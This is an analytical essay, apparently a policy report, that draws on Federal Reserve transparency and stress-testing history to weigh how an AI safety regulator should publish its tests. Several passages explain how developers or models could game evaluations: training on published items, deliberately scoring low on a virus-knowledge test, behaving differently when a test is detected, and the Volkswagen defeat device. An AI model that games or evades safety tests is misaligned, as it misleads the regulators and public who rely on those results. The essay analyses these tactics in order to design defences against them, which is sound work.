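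*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott that introduced economists to the problem, gives a similar example. A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain and says it will not pay for dams. But people know that the government will protect the houses once there are enough of them, so they build. An official who did not have to win an election might find it easier to refuse to pay for the dam, or to refuse to approve an AI model.

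But the case for delegation is weaker for AI safety than for inflation. In the Barro–Gordon model, a government that gives up surprise inflation loses nothing, because people would have anticipated it anyway. Approving a useful AI model brings real benefits even when everybody expects the approval, so a regulator that blocks it deprives people of those benefits. Alesina and Summers found that countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no apparent loss in economic performance, but nobody can assume that independent AI regulation will also come without losses.

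Appointing someone stricter than the public is also riskier at an AI regulator than at a central bank. Everyone can see when a central bank governor is too strict, because inflation falls below the target. But when an overly strict AI regulator blocks a model that would have done little harm, nobody observes what the model would have done. Protecting the regulator's officials from politicians would not correct their incentive to be too cautious.

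Making a regulator independent also doesn't remove foreign competition. A country can keep its own inflation low while prices rise rapidly in neighbouring countries, especially if its exchange rate floats. But if one country blocks a dangerous AI model and another releases an equivalent, people in the first country may face much of the same risk without the benefits. An independent regulator that understood this might approve the domestic model for the same reason a minister would.

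Public expectations help a central bank control inflation. If people believe that inflation will be 2%, they ask for wages and set prices accordingly, which helps to keep it there. Jacques Delors, a former president of the European Commission, is supposed to have said, "Not all Germans believe in God, but they all believe in the Bundesbank." Public confidence in an AI regulator would not work in the same way, because it would not make a model any less able to help an amateur make a virus.

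The beliefs of developers matter more, because a company that is sure the regulator will enforce its limit will probably build safeguards before it asks for approval. Published criteria and a record of past refusals could therefore make an AI regulator more effective, much as a record of low inflation helps a central bank. But the audience would be a small number of companies, and the regulator could inform them privately. The expectations argument thus supports clear and consistent criteria more strongly than it supports full publication.

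### The conditions behind the evidence

Central banks are unusually easy to study because their main goal is also a published number, whereas an AI regulator's limit on a test score would be only a proxy for its goal.

An outside body usually measures the central bank's results, too. In many countries, a separate statistics office collects prices and publishes the inflation rate every month. An AI regulator that designed, ran and reported its own tests would produce the evidence for its own success. Serious harms from AI may also be too rare for their frequency to show much about how well the regulator is doing.

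The studies also depended on long records from many central banks. Even with five decades of data from 155 countries, Jung and colleagues needed strong assumptions to argue that independence caused the improvement, and the full effect of a reform took about ten years. Only a few government bodies test advanced AI systems. Developers replace their models within months, so by the time anyone could run a similar study, the regulator would be judging very different systems.

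A government could still copy part of the arrangement now by having a body other than the regulator collect reports of AI harm. The number of reports would be an imperfect measure, since some harms go unnoticed and a rise in reporting can be mistaken for a rise in danger. But the regulator would no longer control all the evidence about its own performance, and researchers would have a record from before any new disclosure rules took effect.

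## What publication does to experts and to those who rely on them

Studies of inflation cannot easily isolate the effect of openness. But the Federal Reserve became more open almost by accident in 1993, and we have a record of what its officials said before and after.

### The 1993 transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven Federal Reserve governors and the presidents of the 12 regional banks, and 12 of the 19 vote at any one time. Starting in the 1970s, staff taped the committee's meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff later erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but first typed a nearly verbatim transcript and kept a copy.

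Most members learned this on a conference call on 15 October 1993. Congress was holding hearings on the Federal Reserve's openness, under pressure from Representative Henry Gonzalez, who was angry about its secrecy and leaks to financial markets. Alan Greenspan, the chair, was at first evasive about the transcripts. He had warned Congress that members tested half-formed ideas on one another, and that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". As the pressure grew, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and it formally extended the policy to new ones in February 1995.

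Economists call an event like this a natural experiment because it changed people's working conditions for reasons unrelated to what researchers want to measure. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) explain in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* that the committee opened its records for reasons other than unhappiness with its debates, and that the news surprised nearly everyone. Researchers can therefore compare what the same members said when they expected privacy and when they expected publication.

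### Disagreement in speech and in votes

For *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each speaker agreed with Greenspan's proposal. Members with a vote disagreed aloud with his proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time, but the official dissent rate was only 7.5%. Members without a vote disagreed aloud 19.3% of the time. Meade originally reported these rates of spoken disagreement as 28% and 34%, and corrected them after two economists pointed out an error.

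Even in the corrected figures, some members argued for one rate and voted for another. Meade suggests they may have saved formal dissent for large disagreements, worried that frequent dissents would weaken the institution, or felt they should support a chair who had to defend the decision before Congress.

Published votes can therefore hide disagreement that a transcript would reveal, unless members stop disagreeing aloud because they expect a transcript to be published. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found evidence of this reluctance in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, which reports that members voiced dissent less often after the 1993 change. Their 2004 working paper reports this effect both for interest rates and for the committee's "bias", its signal about which way rates might move next.

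Comparing dissent before and after publication cannot fully separate the effect of publication from other changes in those years, such as the economy's recovery from recession. Hansen and his co-authors reanalysed the same measure of dissent while controlling for the circumstances of each meeting. They looked for a larger fall among newer members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations. They found one, but it was not statistically significant. Dissent could still have fallen among all members alike, which a comparison between newer and longer-serving members would miss.

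Members continued to express doubts. In April 2012, Governor Sarah Bloom Raskin supported a decision to take no action, and her vote showed only agreement, but she told her colleagues that markets might interpret the decision as a move towards tighter money.

### Better preparation and less debate

Theories about experts who care about their careers predict that publication makes them prepare harder, because outsiders will see their work (the *discipline effect*), but also makes them avoid standing out, in case they alone turn out to be wrong (the *conformity effect*). Both effects should be strongest for newcomers, because outsiders have had less time to judge their ability.

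Hansen and colleagues tested this on the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, comparing about four years before it with about four years after. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used software that groups words into topics to measure what each member talked about. They also analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members presented views of the economy that they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare.

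| Average change per member after publication | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | Up 10% (weak evidence) | Up 30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | Down 16% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | Down 29% |
| Numbers used | Up 53% | Up 45% |

Members made longer speeches with more figures and debated one another less. Some of the fall in the number of statements may be due to editing, because the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections.

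The researchers then compared newcomers with colleagues who had about 20 more years of experience at the Federal Reserve. This comparison controls for anything that affected everyone at a meeting equally. The differences below are percentages of the average level before publication.

When discussing the economy, newcomers increased their use of numbers by 48% more than the veterans did and covered a wider range of topics, which looks like better preparation. When discussing policy, they also used more numbers, but they kept to a narrower range of topics. They cut their questions by 52% more than the veterans did and their statements by 34% more. Their estimated probability of agreeing with Greenspan rose by 3.5% relative to the veterans'. This result is fragile, since it lost statistical significance when the researchers sorted the text into 70 topics instead of 40. As a check, the researchers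 repeated the comparison with a false date, October 1990, and found almost no significant effects.

To judge which effect mattered more, Hansen and his co-authors measured whether other members later took up the topics a person had raised. Newcomers became more influential by this measure. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They concluded that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect.

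This conclusion is less secure than the finding that behaviour changed. A newcomer who sticks to the subjects everyone else is discussing could appear influential only because the committee returns to those subjects next time. The researchers acknowledge that the result does not show that monetary policy improved.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses the 1993 change to estimate what motivated the committee's members. It finds that the benefits of their wish to look competent and unbiased outweighed the distortions it caused. But it compares them with members who don't care about their reputations at all, whereas officials who meet in private still have reputations among their colleagues.

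In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018), Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes used a laboratory experiment to isolate the effect of openness. They gave members of small committees private clues of varying accuracy and a reason to appear competent, then had them discuss and vote under three levels of openness. Openness made the committees worse at combining their clues, although participants shared more than the theory predicted. The experiment tested the main cost of openness but not the main benefit found at the Federal Reserve, because participants were given their clues and had no opportunity to prepare harder.

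### Seeing what experts do and seeing what happens

Prat (2004), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes observing an expert's action from observing its consequences. For example, a fund manager's action is the choice of investments, and the consequence is the return. Investors who see only the return give the manager a reason to seek a good one. If they also see the investments, the manager may choose whatever they would expect a clever manager to choose.

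Suppose a manager must choose between large, established companies and small technology firms, and each group is equally likely to do better. Half of all managers are skilled, but no manager knows whether he is one of them. A skilled manager's research is right 90% of the time when technology firms are going to do better, but only 60% of the time when established companies are. An unskilled manager's research is right 55% of the time in either case.

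If investors see only whether the choice succeeded, they put the chance that the manager is skilled at 58% after a success and 36% after a failure. He therefore follows his research, which leads to the right choice 65% of the time across all managers. Now suppose investors can also see what he chose, and they assume he followed his research.

| Manager's choice | Chance that he is skilled, if the choice succeeds | Chance that he is skilled, if it fails |
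|---|---|---|
| Technology firms | 62% | 47% |
| Established companies | 52% | 18% |

To investors, choosing technology firms looks like a sign of a skilled manager. If a manager's research favours established companies, he can expect an average rating of 41% if he follows it and 52% if he ignores it. He therefore buys technology firms whatever his research shows, and he is right only half the time. Once investors realise that every manager does the same, they can't infer anything about skill from the choice.

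The harm Prat describes from observing experts' actions arises when one choice is a much stronger sign of ability than the others. He also finds that revealing actions is safer when outsiders are more likely to see the consequences, because an expert who makes a choice just to look clever will fail more often.

Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that observing the consequences of an expert's decision can also make the expert too keen to be proved right when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. For example, a reviewer might think there is a 10% chance that an AI model would help someone cause a disaster. Clearing the model would probably prove right, but blocking it could still be the better decision.

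According to the accountability argument, outsiders must judge an AI regulator by its methods and reasons because the outcomes are slow to appear. Prat's model suggests that these are the conditions in which experts are most tempted to perform for an audience. Both points can be true, but the expert in his model only makes a choice, whereas a regulator's reviewers can also explain theirs. Other experts can check a written argument, so it is harder to fake than a vote. Publishing individual votes with reasons would therefore be safer than publishing the votes alone.

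### What to publish, and when

The Federal Reserve compromises by releasing details of each meeting in stages. The committee announces its decision and names any dissenters the same day, publishes minutes three weeks later, and releases transcripts after about five years. The early releases tell the public what the committee decided and broadly why, while the delay keeps individual remarks from moving markets.

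Old transcripts are still useful. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes a project that used several decades of transcripts to record what each member wanted and how they justified it. But delaying publication by five years does not remove its effect on how members speak, since the changes that Hansen and his co-authors found all occurred under that delay.

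The Bank of England separates discussion from explanation. Hansen and colleagues describe an arrangement in which members of its rate-setting committee debated freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015, the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after an eight-year delay, but not those of the first. This encourages members to prepare their arguments without exposing their first thoughts. But outsiders cannot check whether the prepared reasons match the ones that persuaded members.

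Publication can also push the real debate into private conversations before the meeting. Greenspan used to visit the other governors individually before meetings to tell them which way he was leaning. Such conversations probably don't explain the results on newcomers, because most of those results were stronger among the regional presidents, who were less likely to take part. The committee also follows rules close to those of a federal open-government law, which discourage the whole group from meeting informally. An AI regulator without such rules could make its decisions privately before a meeting, and even a full transcript of the meeting wouldn't show how it made them.

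### What an AI panel might leave unsaid

Nobody has run a comparable study of an AI safety panel, so what follows is inferred from evidence on the Federal Reserve and from theory. In the invented biology test described earlier, one board member objected that the margin of error extended above the regulator's limit. Publication would probably encourage this kind of objection, because the member can prepare it in advance and defend it with a number. A member who merely suspected that the 30 tasks were too easy might keep quiet, as might a new member who didn't understand how the experts had marked half-right answers.

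This would be a greater loss for an AI regulator than for a central bank. Economists have measured inflation for generations, but AI evaluators are still working out what to measure, and a vague suspicion may be the first sign that a test is flawed. Career concerns may also be stronger, because a reviewer who hopes to work for an AI company might hesitate to criticise its model in a transcript.

It is harder to predict which way publication would push the panel's decisions. Members may raise too many alarms if people admire reviewers who spot hidden dangers, or they may clear too many models if they fear looking like the only alarmist.

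The Federal Reserve studies concern verbatim transcripts, so they are not evidence against publishing criteria, findings, votes or written reasons. An AI panel could publish all four with its decision and keep its exploratory discussion private. It could record that discussion for an inspector general or a legislative committee to review if someone alleges misconduct, although members might speak less freely if they expected anyone to listen to the recording.

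### How a public signal can mislead

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) that published information can also lead the people who use it to make worse decisions, even if they are rational and know how unreliable it is.

In their model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the risk from an AI system. Everyone sees the same public signal, which has precision α, and each person also has a private signal with precision β. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so doubling a signal's typical error cuts its precision to a quarter. Each person wants to be close to the truth but also, with weight r, close to what everyone else does.

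The public signal helps with both aims, because it contains information about the truth and about how other people will act. People therefore give it a weight of α/(α + β(1−r)), whereas someone who cared only about the truth would give it α/(α + β). They give the rest of the weight to their private signal. The expected squared distance between a person's action and the truth is then:

Loss = (α + β(1−r)²) / (α + β(1−r))²

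Suppose people care a lot about matching one another, with r = 0.75, and each private signal has a precision of 1.

| Precision of the public signal (α) | Weight people give it | Weight it deserves | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 5% | 1.25 |
| 0.125 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |

A very poor public signal makes people worse off than no signal, because its error pulls everyone in the same direction. Publishing a warning about its reliability would not solve this, because the people in the model already know how reliable the signal is, but each expects the others to follow it.

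Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model favours transparency under most reasonable assumptions. A public signal is worse than silence only if α is less than β(2r−1), which cannot happen if r is 0.5 or lower, or if the public signal is at least as precise as each private one. Making an existing public signal slightly more precise does harm only when α/β is below (2r−1)(1−r), which is at most one-eighth, when r is 0.75. Svensson thought it unlikely that a central bank, with its large research staff, would know so much less than an individual member of the public.

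The model also assumes that society gains nothing when people match one another. If it does gain, for example because hospitals that use the same AI system can warn one another about its faults, a shared signal is more valuable than the table suggests.

### When an official verdict could crowd out other checks

Applying the model to an AI regulator is again an inference. Buyers of AI systems probably care about what others choose. A hospital may feel safer with a system that most other hospitals use, because nobody will single it out for blame if the system fails. But most hospitals know little about an AI model's risks, and a regulator with legal access to the model should know much more. Svensson's reply is convincing in the hospitals' case, and an official verdict would probably help them.

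The danger is greater for users who can run good tests of their own. A bank's security team might test a model against the bank's own systems, while the regulator relies on a general hacking test. With r at 0.75, the official verdict would do more harm than good if its typical error were more than about 1.4 times that of each bank's own test. Banks might then adopt a model that their own staff distrusted because they expected other banks to adopt it.

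A published verdict could also discourage outsiders from doing their own tests, an effect that Morris and Shin's basic model leaves out. In the table, a public signal with a precision of 0.5 leaves the loss unchanged at 1.00. If outsiders then test less and the precision of their own information falls from 1 to 0.25, the loss rises to 1.63. With a public signal of precision 1, the same cutback would give a loss of 0.90, still lower than the 1.00 with no official verdict. Outsiders would also save money on testing, so a modest drop in accuracy might be worth it.

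A regulator can reduce these risks by publishing the score and its margin of error with the verdict, which gives everyone a more precise signal. Publishing its methods would also help outsiders run their own tests. But if they all copy the regulator's method, they will repeat its mistakes, and their agreement with the official result will look like independent confirmation.

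## When publishing a test weakens it, and what can be published anyway

Publishing a method lets outsiders check it, but it can also spoil the test or help someone do harm. Three objections to publication each justify hiding different material for a different length of time.

A company that knows what is in a test can train its model to pass without making it safe. This is a problem only because a test covers just a sample of the harmful requests people might make, since a model trained to refuse all of them would be safe. Most of the risk ends when the regulator stops using the published test items.

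People who intend harm can also learn from a published test. National security objections, like those in the American lawsuit, are mainly about this risk, and some test material never becomes safe to publish.

Publication can also expose trade secrets, such as how a company built its safeguards or what an unreleased product can do. This objection applies only to information the company supplied. The regulator writes its own criteria and test items, so a company's secrets are rarely a good reason to hide them.

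A regulator that withholds something should therefore give its specific reason. If it says only that disclosure would be "harmful", outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy should ever end. If it says it is withholding test items only to prevent gaming, for example, outsiders can expect to see the items once the regulator stops using them.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its models partly secret

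Bank regulators have argued about these problems much longer than AI testers have. The Federal Reserve regularly tests whether large US banks could keep lending through a severe recession. It invents a downturn, described by 28 variables such as the unemployment rate, and runs each bank's data through 21 linked statistical models to estimate its losses and income over nine quarters.

Since 2020, the results have helped set how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and regulators measure it against the bank's assets, weighted by risk. Suppose a bank starts with capital of 12% and the models project a fall to 9%. The bank must then hold an extra 3%, plus enough to cover a year of planned dividends. If its weighted assets are $1 trillion, each percentage point is $10 billion of capital, so the bank has a strong reason to learn how the models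 work.

The Federal Reserve has long published the scenario before its stress test and each bank's results afterwards. In AI evaluation terms, it disclosed the test items and findings but kept most of the scoring rules secret. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), it described its models only broadly until 2018. From 2019, it disclosed more about certain equations and key variables and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still did not publish the full models.

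The usual reason for keeping the models secret was that banks could game them. Suppose the model for commercial property loans uses the size of each loan relative to the building's value, but no information about the tenants. A bank that knew this could lend heavily against offices whose only tenant was close to bankruptcy, which would raise its real risk without changing its test result.

Publication could also lead banks to copy the regulator's model. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a memo to the Federal Reserve's board, lists a "model monoculture" among the possible drawbacks. If banks replaced their own risk models with the regulator's, they would all overlook the same dangers. Similarly, if every AI developer built its safeguards around the regulator's published scoring system, an attacker who found a way past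 one product could use it on the others.

But secrecy also has a drawback. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) accept that revealing regulators' models leads to gaming, but argue that hiding them can make banks too afraid of failing the test to make investments that would benefit society.

Suppose a loan to a new factory would earn a bank $3 million if the bank passes its test, but cost it $10 million if the loan makes it fail. The bank thinks there is a 30% chance that the loan would make it fail under the regulator's secret model. Lending would lose the bank $0.9 million on average, so it turns the factory down, even though it would probably have passed. If the regulator reveals the model, the bank will make the loan whenever it would still pass, including when the model is wrong and the loan is dangerous.

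The regulator could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier to pass. Leitner and Williams find that this can solve the problem of too little investment, but that some disclosure may still be better, for example when banks have a high appetite for risk or a capital shortage would do little damage. In an earlier version, Leitner and Williams (2017) concluded that secrecy is not the best policy if the regulator can choose the pass mark and is sufficiently uncertain about the banks' characteristics. The argument is theoretical, so it shows that there is a trade-off but not how much the Federal Reserve should have revealed.

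AI developers could react to secrecy in the same way. A developer that doesn't know which answers will count against its model might make the model refuse harmless questions about viruses, which would make it less useful to medical researchers. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its criteria and a few sample answers with their marks, much as the Federal Reserve used hypothetical loan portfolios.

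### How the Federal Reserve came to publish its models

Critics of the secret models also doubted their accuracy. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec complained that independent reviewers could not check how well the models performed because they were confidential. Using data from the 2008 financial crisis, he argued that inaccurate models could lead banks to put resources in the wrong places, at considerable cost.

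In December 2024, banking trade groups sued the Federal Reserve. They complained that opaque models had produced volatile and sometimes unjust results (Hintze, 2026). The Federal Reserve announced that same month that it would propose changes, and it proposed them in October 2025.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) offered the critics almost everything they had requested. The Federal Reserve published its models' equations, variables and coefficients, their assumptions and limitations, the reasons for its choices, and the alternatives. It also proposed to invite comments on the scenarios every year, consult the public before any material change to a model, and respond to substantive comments before the change took effect.

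Aiken and colleagues explain that a change would count as material if it could move any one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or move the ratios of all the banks by an average of at least 0.1 points. The Federal Reserve could make smaller changes without consultation but would have to list them afterwards. This is a useful precedent for an AI regulator, which will need to correct ambiguous questions and software bugs without consulting the public each time.

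The staff expected publication to increase confidence that the tests were fair, bring in suggestions from academics and financial analysts, and help banks plan by showing them how their business affected their capital requirements. But the same knowledge helps a bank that wants to game the test. The staff also warned that consultation could delay changes to the models "while risks build up" in areas where the test is lenient.

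In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones using models that took account of public comments. It approved the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They were largely the same as the proposals, but *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reported that two new provisions had come from public comments. On 3 December, the trade groups told a federal court in Ohio that they were dropping their lawsuit, a decision that *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) linked to the new rules.

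Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the changes. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports his warning that they would significantly weaken the test, leaving it without credibility and unable to judge effectively whether the largest banks had enough capital. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍, reports a broader objection from Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official who now works for the campaign group Better Markets. He thought the Federal Reserve should stop using an increasingly hollow exercise to set capital requirements and instead use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

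Barr may be right, but there is no evidence yet either way, because the 2027 test will be the first to use the models in the final rules. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's last two results. It expects this and the other changes to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Because the rules changed several things at once, if banks later have too little capital, it will be hard to tell how much publication contributed.

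The banks' victory is also weak evidence that the public wanted or needed the formulas. The companies being tested demanded them, had the money to sue for them, and stood to gain the most from them. AI developers could likewise demand an evaluator's scoring rules in the name of transparency. A regulator should ask whether publishing those rules would help anyone besides the developers judge its work.

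One detail of the Federal Reserve's new timetable could help an AI regulator limit gaming. The Federal Reserve proposed to test banks on their balance sheets as of 30 September instead of 31 December, and to publish each year's draft scenario around 15 October. It chose these dates to make time for comments, but they also mean that a bank would see the scenario too late to rearrange most of the portfolio being tested. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to hand over a frozen copy of its model before the regulator publishes any test items. The developer could still train its next model on those items, so the regulator would need new ones to test that model.

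### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Car makers knew the official emissions test in detail, including the sequence of speeds a car would run at in the laboratory. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected when a test was probably under way, from signs such as the wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. The software then turned the pollution controls fully on, but turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

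Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They measured the same pollutants under conditions that Volkswagen had not prepared for. They had no access to the software and were not looking for fraud. They reported the discrepancy in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the deception to US regulators the following year.

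Keeping the laboratory test secret would have made the deception harder, but it would also have made it harder for honest manufacturers to design compliant cars. A second test in varied, unannounced conditions would have exposed the deception without hindering those manufacturers. AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

### Published items in training data

Even an honest developer can accidentally train a model on a published test, a problem researchers call *contamination*. Developers train large language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Once a regulator publishes a test item, other people may copy it into research papers, software collections and online discussions, often with the answer. Software that gathers training data then collects these copies. The model may learn the answer to that question without learning to handle similar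 ones.

Developers can search their training data for published test items and delete them. But a search for exact wording will miss translations and paraphrases, and a developer that did not make its own training data may be unable to search all of it. So a regulator shouldn't treat a suspiciously high score on published items as proof of cheating.

Contamination can also distort a safety test in either direction. If a test measures how much a model knows about making viruses, a model that has memorised the answers will look more dangerous than it is. If the test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, a model that has seen examples of good refusals will look safer than it is. A developer gaming the virus test would want a low score, so it might train the model to get the published questions wrong. A regulator that looks only for surprisingly high scores would miss this.

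### Comparing published and hidden items

The usual defence is to hold some test items back. Suppose a regulator writes 200 harmful requests to test a chatbot's safeguards, publishes a random half, and requires the chatbot to refuse at least 75%. The developer trains the chatbot on the published requests until it refuses 95% of them, but in general use it refuses only 60% of such requests.

| Items | Share refused | Standard error |
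|---|---|---|
| 100 published items | 95% | 2.2 points |
| 100 hidden items | 60% | 4.9 points |
| All 200 together | 77.5% | Not meaningful, because the halves differ |

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the regulator drew a different set of items. For the hidden half, it is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. In a real test, the hidden score would therefore probably fall within about 10 points of 60%.

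If the regulator pooled all 200 items, the chatbot would pass with 77.5%, but the hidden items show that it should fail. The 35-point gap between the two halves has a standard error of about 5.4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The regulator can publish all of these figures without revealing any hidden items, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

The comparison works only if the two halves are equally hard, so the regulator should choose at random which items to publish. If it published the easier items and kept the harder ones, an honest developer would appear to be cheating. The regulator can also check the split by giving both halves to older models whose training ended before publication.

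Small amounts of gaming are much harder to detect. If training on the published items had raised the refusal rate from 60% to only 65%, the regulator would need about 750 items in each half to make the gap twice its standard error. The regulator should therefore base its decision on the hidden items alone and use the published ones for practice and as a warning sign.

MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, has a similar arrangement for its AILuminate safety test. The test has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, divided between a public practice set and a private official one (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). Developers can use the practice set to see what kind of question to expect and fix real faults before the official test.

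If the regulator sends hidden test questions to a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record them. The regulator can avoid this by running the model on its own machines or in a secure environment that neither side can copy from. Otherwise, it has to treat each question as partly exposed after its first use.

A developer can also work out what the hidden items reward by submitting ten slightly different versions of its model and comparing their scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of learning in a computer simulation of the AI market, with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks, over 40 rounds of about a month each. The simulated developers never saw exactly how a benchmark weighted skills such as coding, communication and safety, but they revised their guesses every time they received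 a score.

Dave and colleagues compared benchmarks that published their items and weights with benchmarks that kept them private. Privacy reduced the gap between a model's score and its customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but increased it on a few. Secrecy made scores less informative when the private version gave more weight to skills that customers did not need.

This is a simulation, and its designers chose many of the rules that produced the result, including how benchmarks and customers value each skill. Dave and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. It also measures customer satisfaction, which is very different from safety. Still, it points to a real weakness of held-out items. They protect a bad test as well as a good one, so if a regulator's hidden questions concern the wrong dangers, outside experts will find it harder to notice.

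### Ways to publish part of a method

Regulators can use several techniques to tell outsiders more about a test without revealing its contents, but none lets the public check everything.

| Technique | What outsiders can verify | What they must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing criteria without items | Whether the reported score meets the limit, and whether every company faced the same limit | That the items measure what the criteria describe |
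| Publishing retired items | How good the old questions were and whether markers treated answers consistently | That the current items are as good |
| Delayed release of the whole file | Whether an old decision followed from its evidence | Every decision made during the delay |
| Cleared outside reviewers | Who the reviewers are and what they concluded | That they were competent and honest, and that the regulator showed them everything |
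| Tiered reports | Whether the public conclusions fit the public evidence | That the missing passages would not change the conclusions |
| Cryptographic commitments | That the regulator fixed its method before the test | That the method was good and that the regulator followed it |

A regulator that publishes its *criteria without items* can still disclose a lot about its test. Maple and colleagues tested eight AI models with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They reported that they started from 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, and that the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% when they added the jailbreaks. They withheld the exact prompts, reusable templates, code and detailed settings.

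They also disclosed that they left one of their 12 jailbreaks out of the analysis because their automated marker could not handle it, and that AI judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. Disclosing these faults helps readers interpret the results but is of little use to an attacker. A regulator could publish the same kind of information about nearly any test.

But readers cannot tell whether the hidden jailbreaks resemble those that criminals use. Hiding them also gives limited protection against gaming, because they came from published research and other known sources. Maple and colleagues warn that a developer could train its model to recognise the typical form of a jailbreak and refuse anything written that way, even a harmless request. A regulator could detect this by writing some harmless requests in that form and counting how many the model refuses.

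*Retired items* let outsiders judge the actual questions, as students and teachers do with old exam papers. A regulator with 200 items might replace 50 each year and publish the ones it drops. It can use the remaining 150 to compare one year's scores with the next. If it replaced all 200 at once, nobody could tell whether models had become safer or the questions had become easier.

Writing good replacements takes time from scarce experts. Developers can also learn the test's style from old items, so scores on new ones may rise a little faster than safety does. Because the regulator could never release its most dangerous items, the public would see only the milder ones, which may not be typical of the rest. The regulator should at least report how many retired items it withheld for this reason.

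Under *delayed release*, the regulator could publish the test items, its marking guide, its raw results and its full reasons after a fixed period, perhaps a year, with dangerous material removed. Statisticians could then recalculate the score and compare how the regulator treated different companies. A fixed date matters because officials who choose when to publish can postpone releasing an embarrassing file. The regulator should still publish its criteria and findings with the decision, because developers replace their models so quickly.

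For material that is too sensitive to publish at all, cleared outside reviewers are the best available check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine AI companies' confidential information under similar controls. Some members of an audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarize or analyze information that even they should not see directly, although the auditors would then have to trust that system.

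A regulator could give reviewers similar access to its own tests. The reviewers could answer the questions themselves, mark a sample of responses without seeing the official marks, and report how often they agreed with the regulator. The regulator could safely publish that figure, which would give the public more information than a statement that the reviewers were satisfied.

Choosing the reviewers is harder. Maple and colleagues reserve their evidence for "authorized auditors and trusted researchers", and they consulted industry partners before deciding what to publish. That may be reasonable for a voluntary consortium, but a regulator that picked its own reviewers could avoid its most persistent critics. A legislature or a scientific academy could choose some of the reviewers. The reviewers should also be free to publish a disagreement, as long as they leave out the sensitive details.

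*Tiered reports* give different readers different versions of the same document. Brundage and colleagues suggest a summarised or redacted report for the public, and a full one for the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. They also want every report to follow a standard structure covering scope, conclusions, reasoning and level of assurance.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say nobody can yet do this. A label giving the level of assurance would be a valuable addition to a regulator's public reports, because readers who could not see the evidence would at least know how much of it came from the company. Several of the paper's contributors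 work for organisations that audit or evaluate AI and would benefit from a market for audits, but the labels would be just as useful in reports by a public body.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings should include the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. For instance, a public summary might say that a result applies only while the developer keeps a particular safeguard switched on. Otherwise, people could keep trusting a redacted report about a model that has since changed.

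*Cryptographic commitments* address the separate worry that the regulator might change its test after seeing the results. They use a hash function, standard software that turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Anyone who has the file can calculate its fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint.

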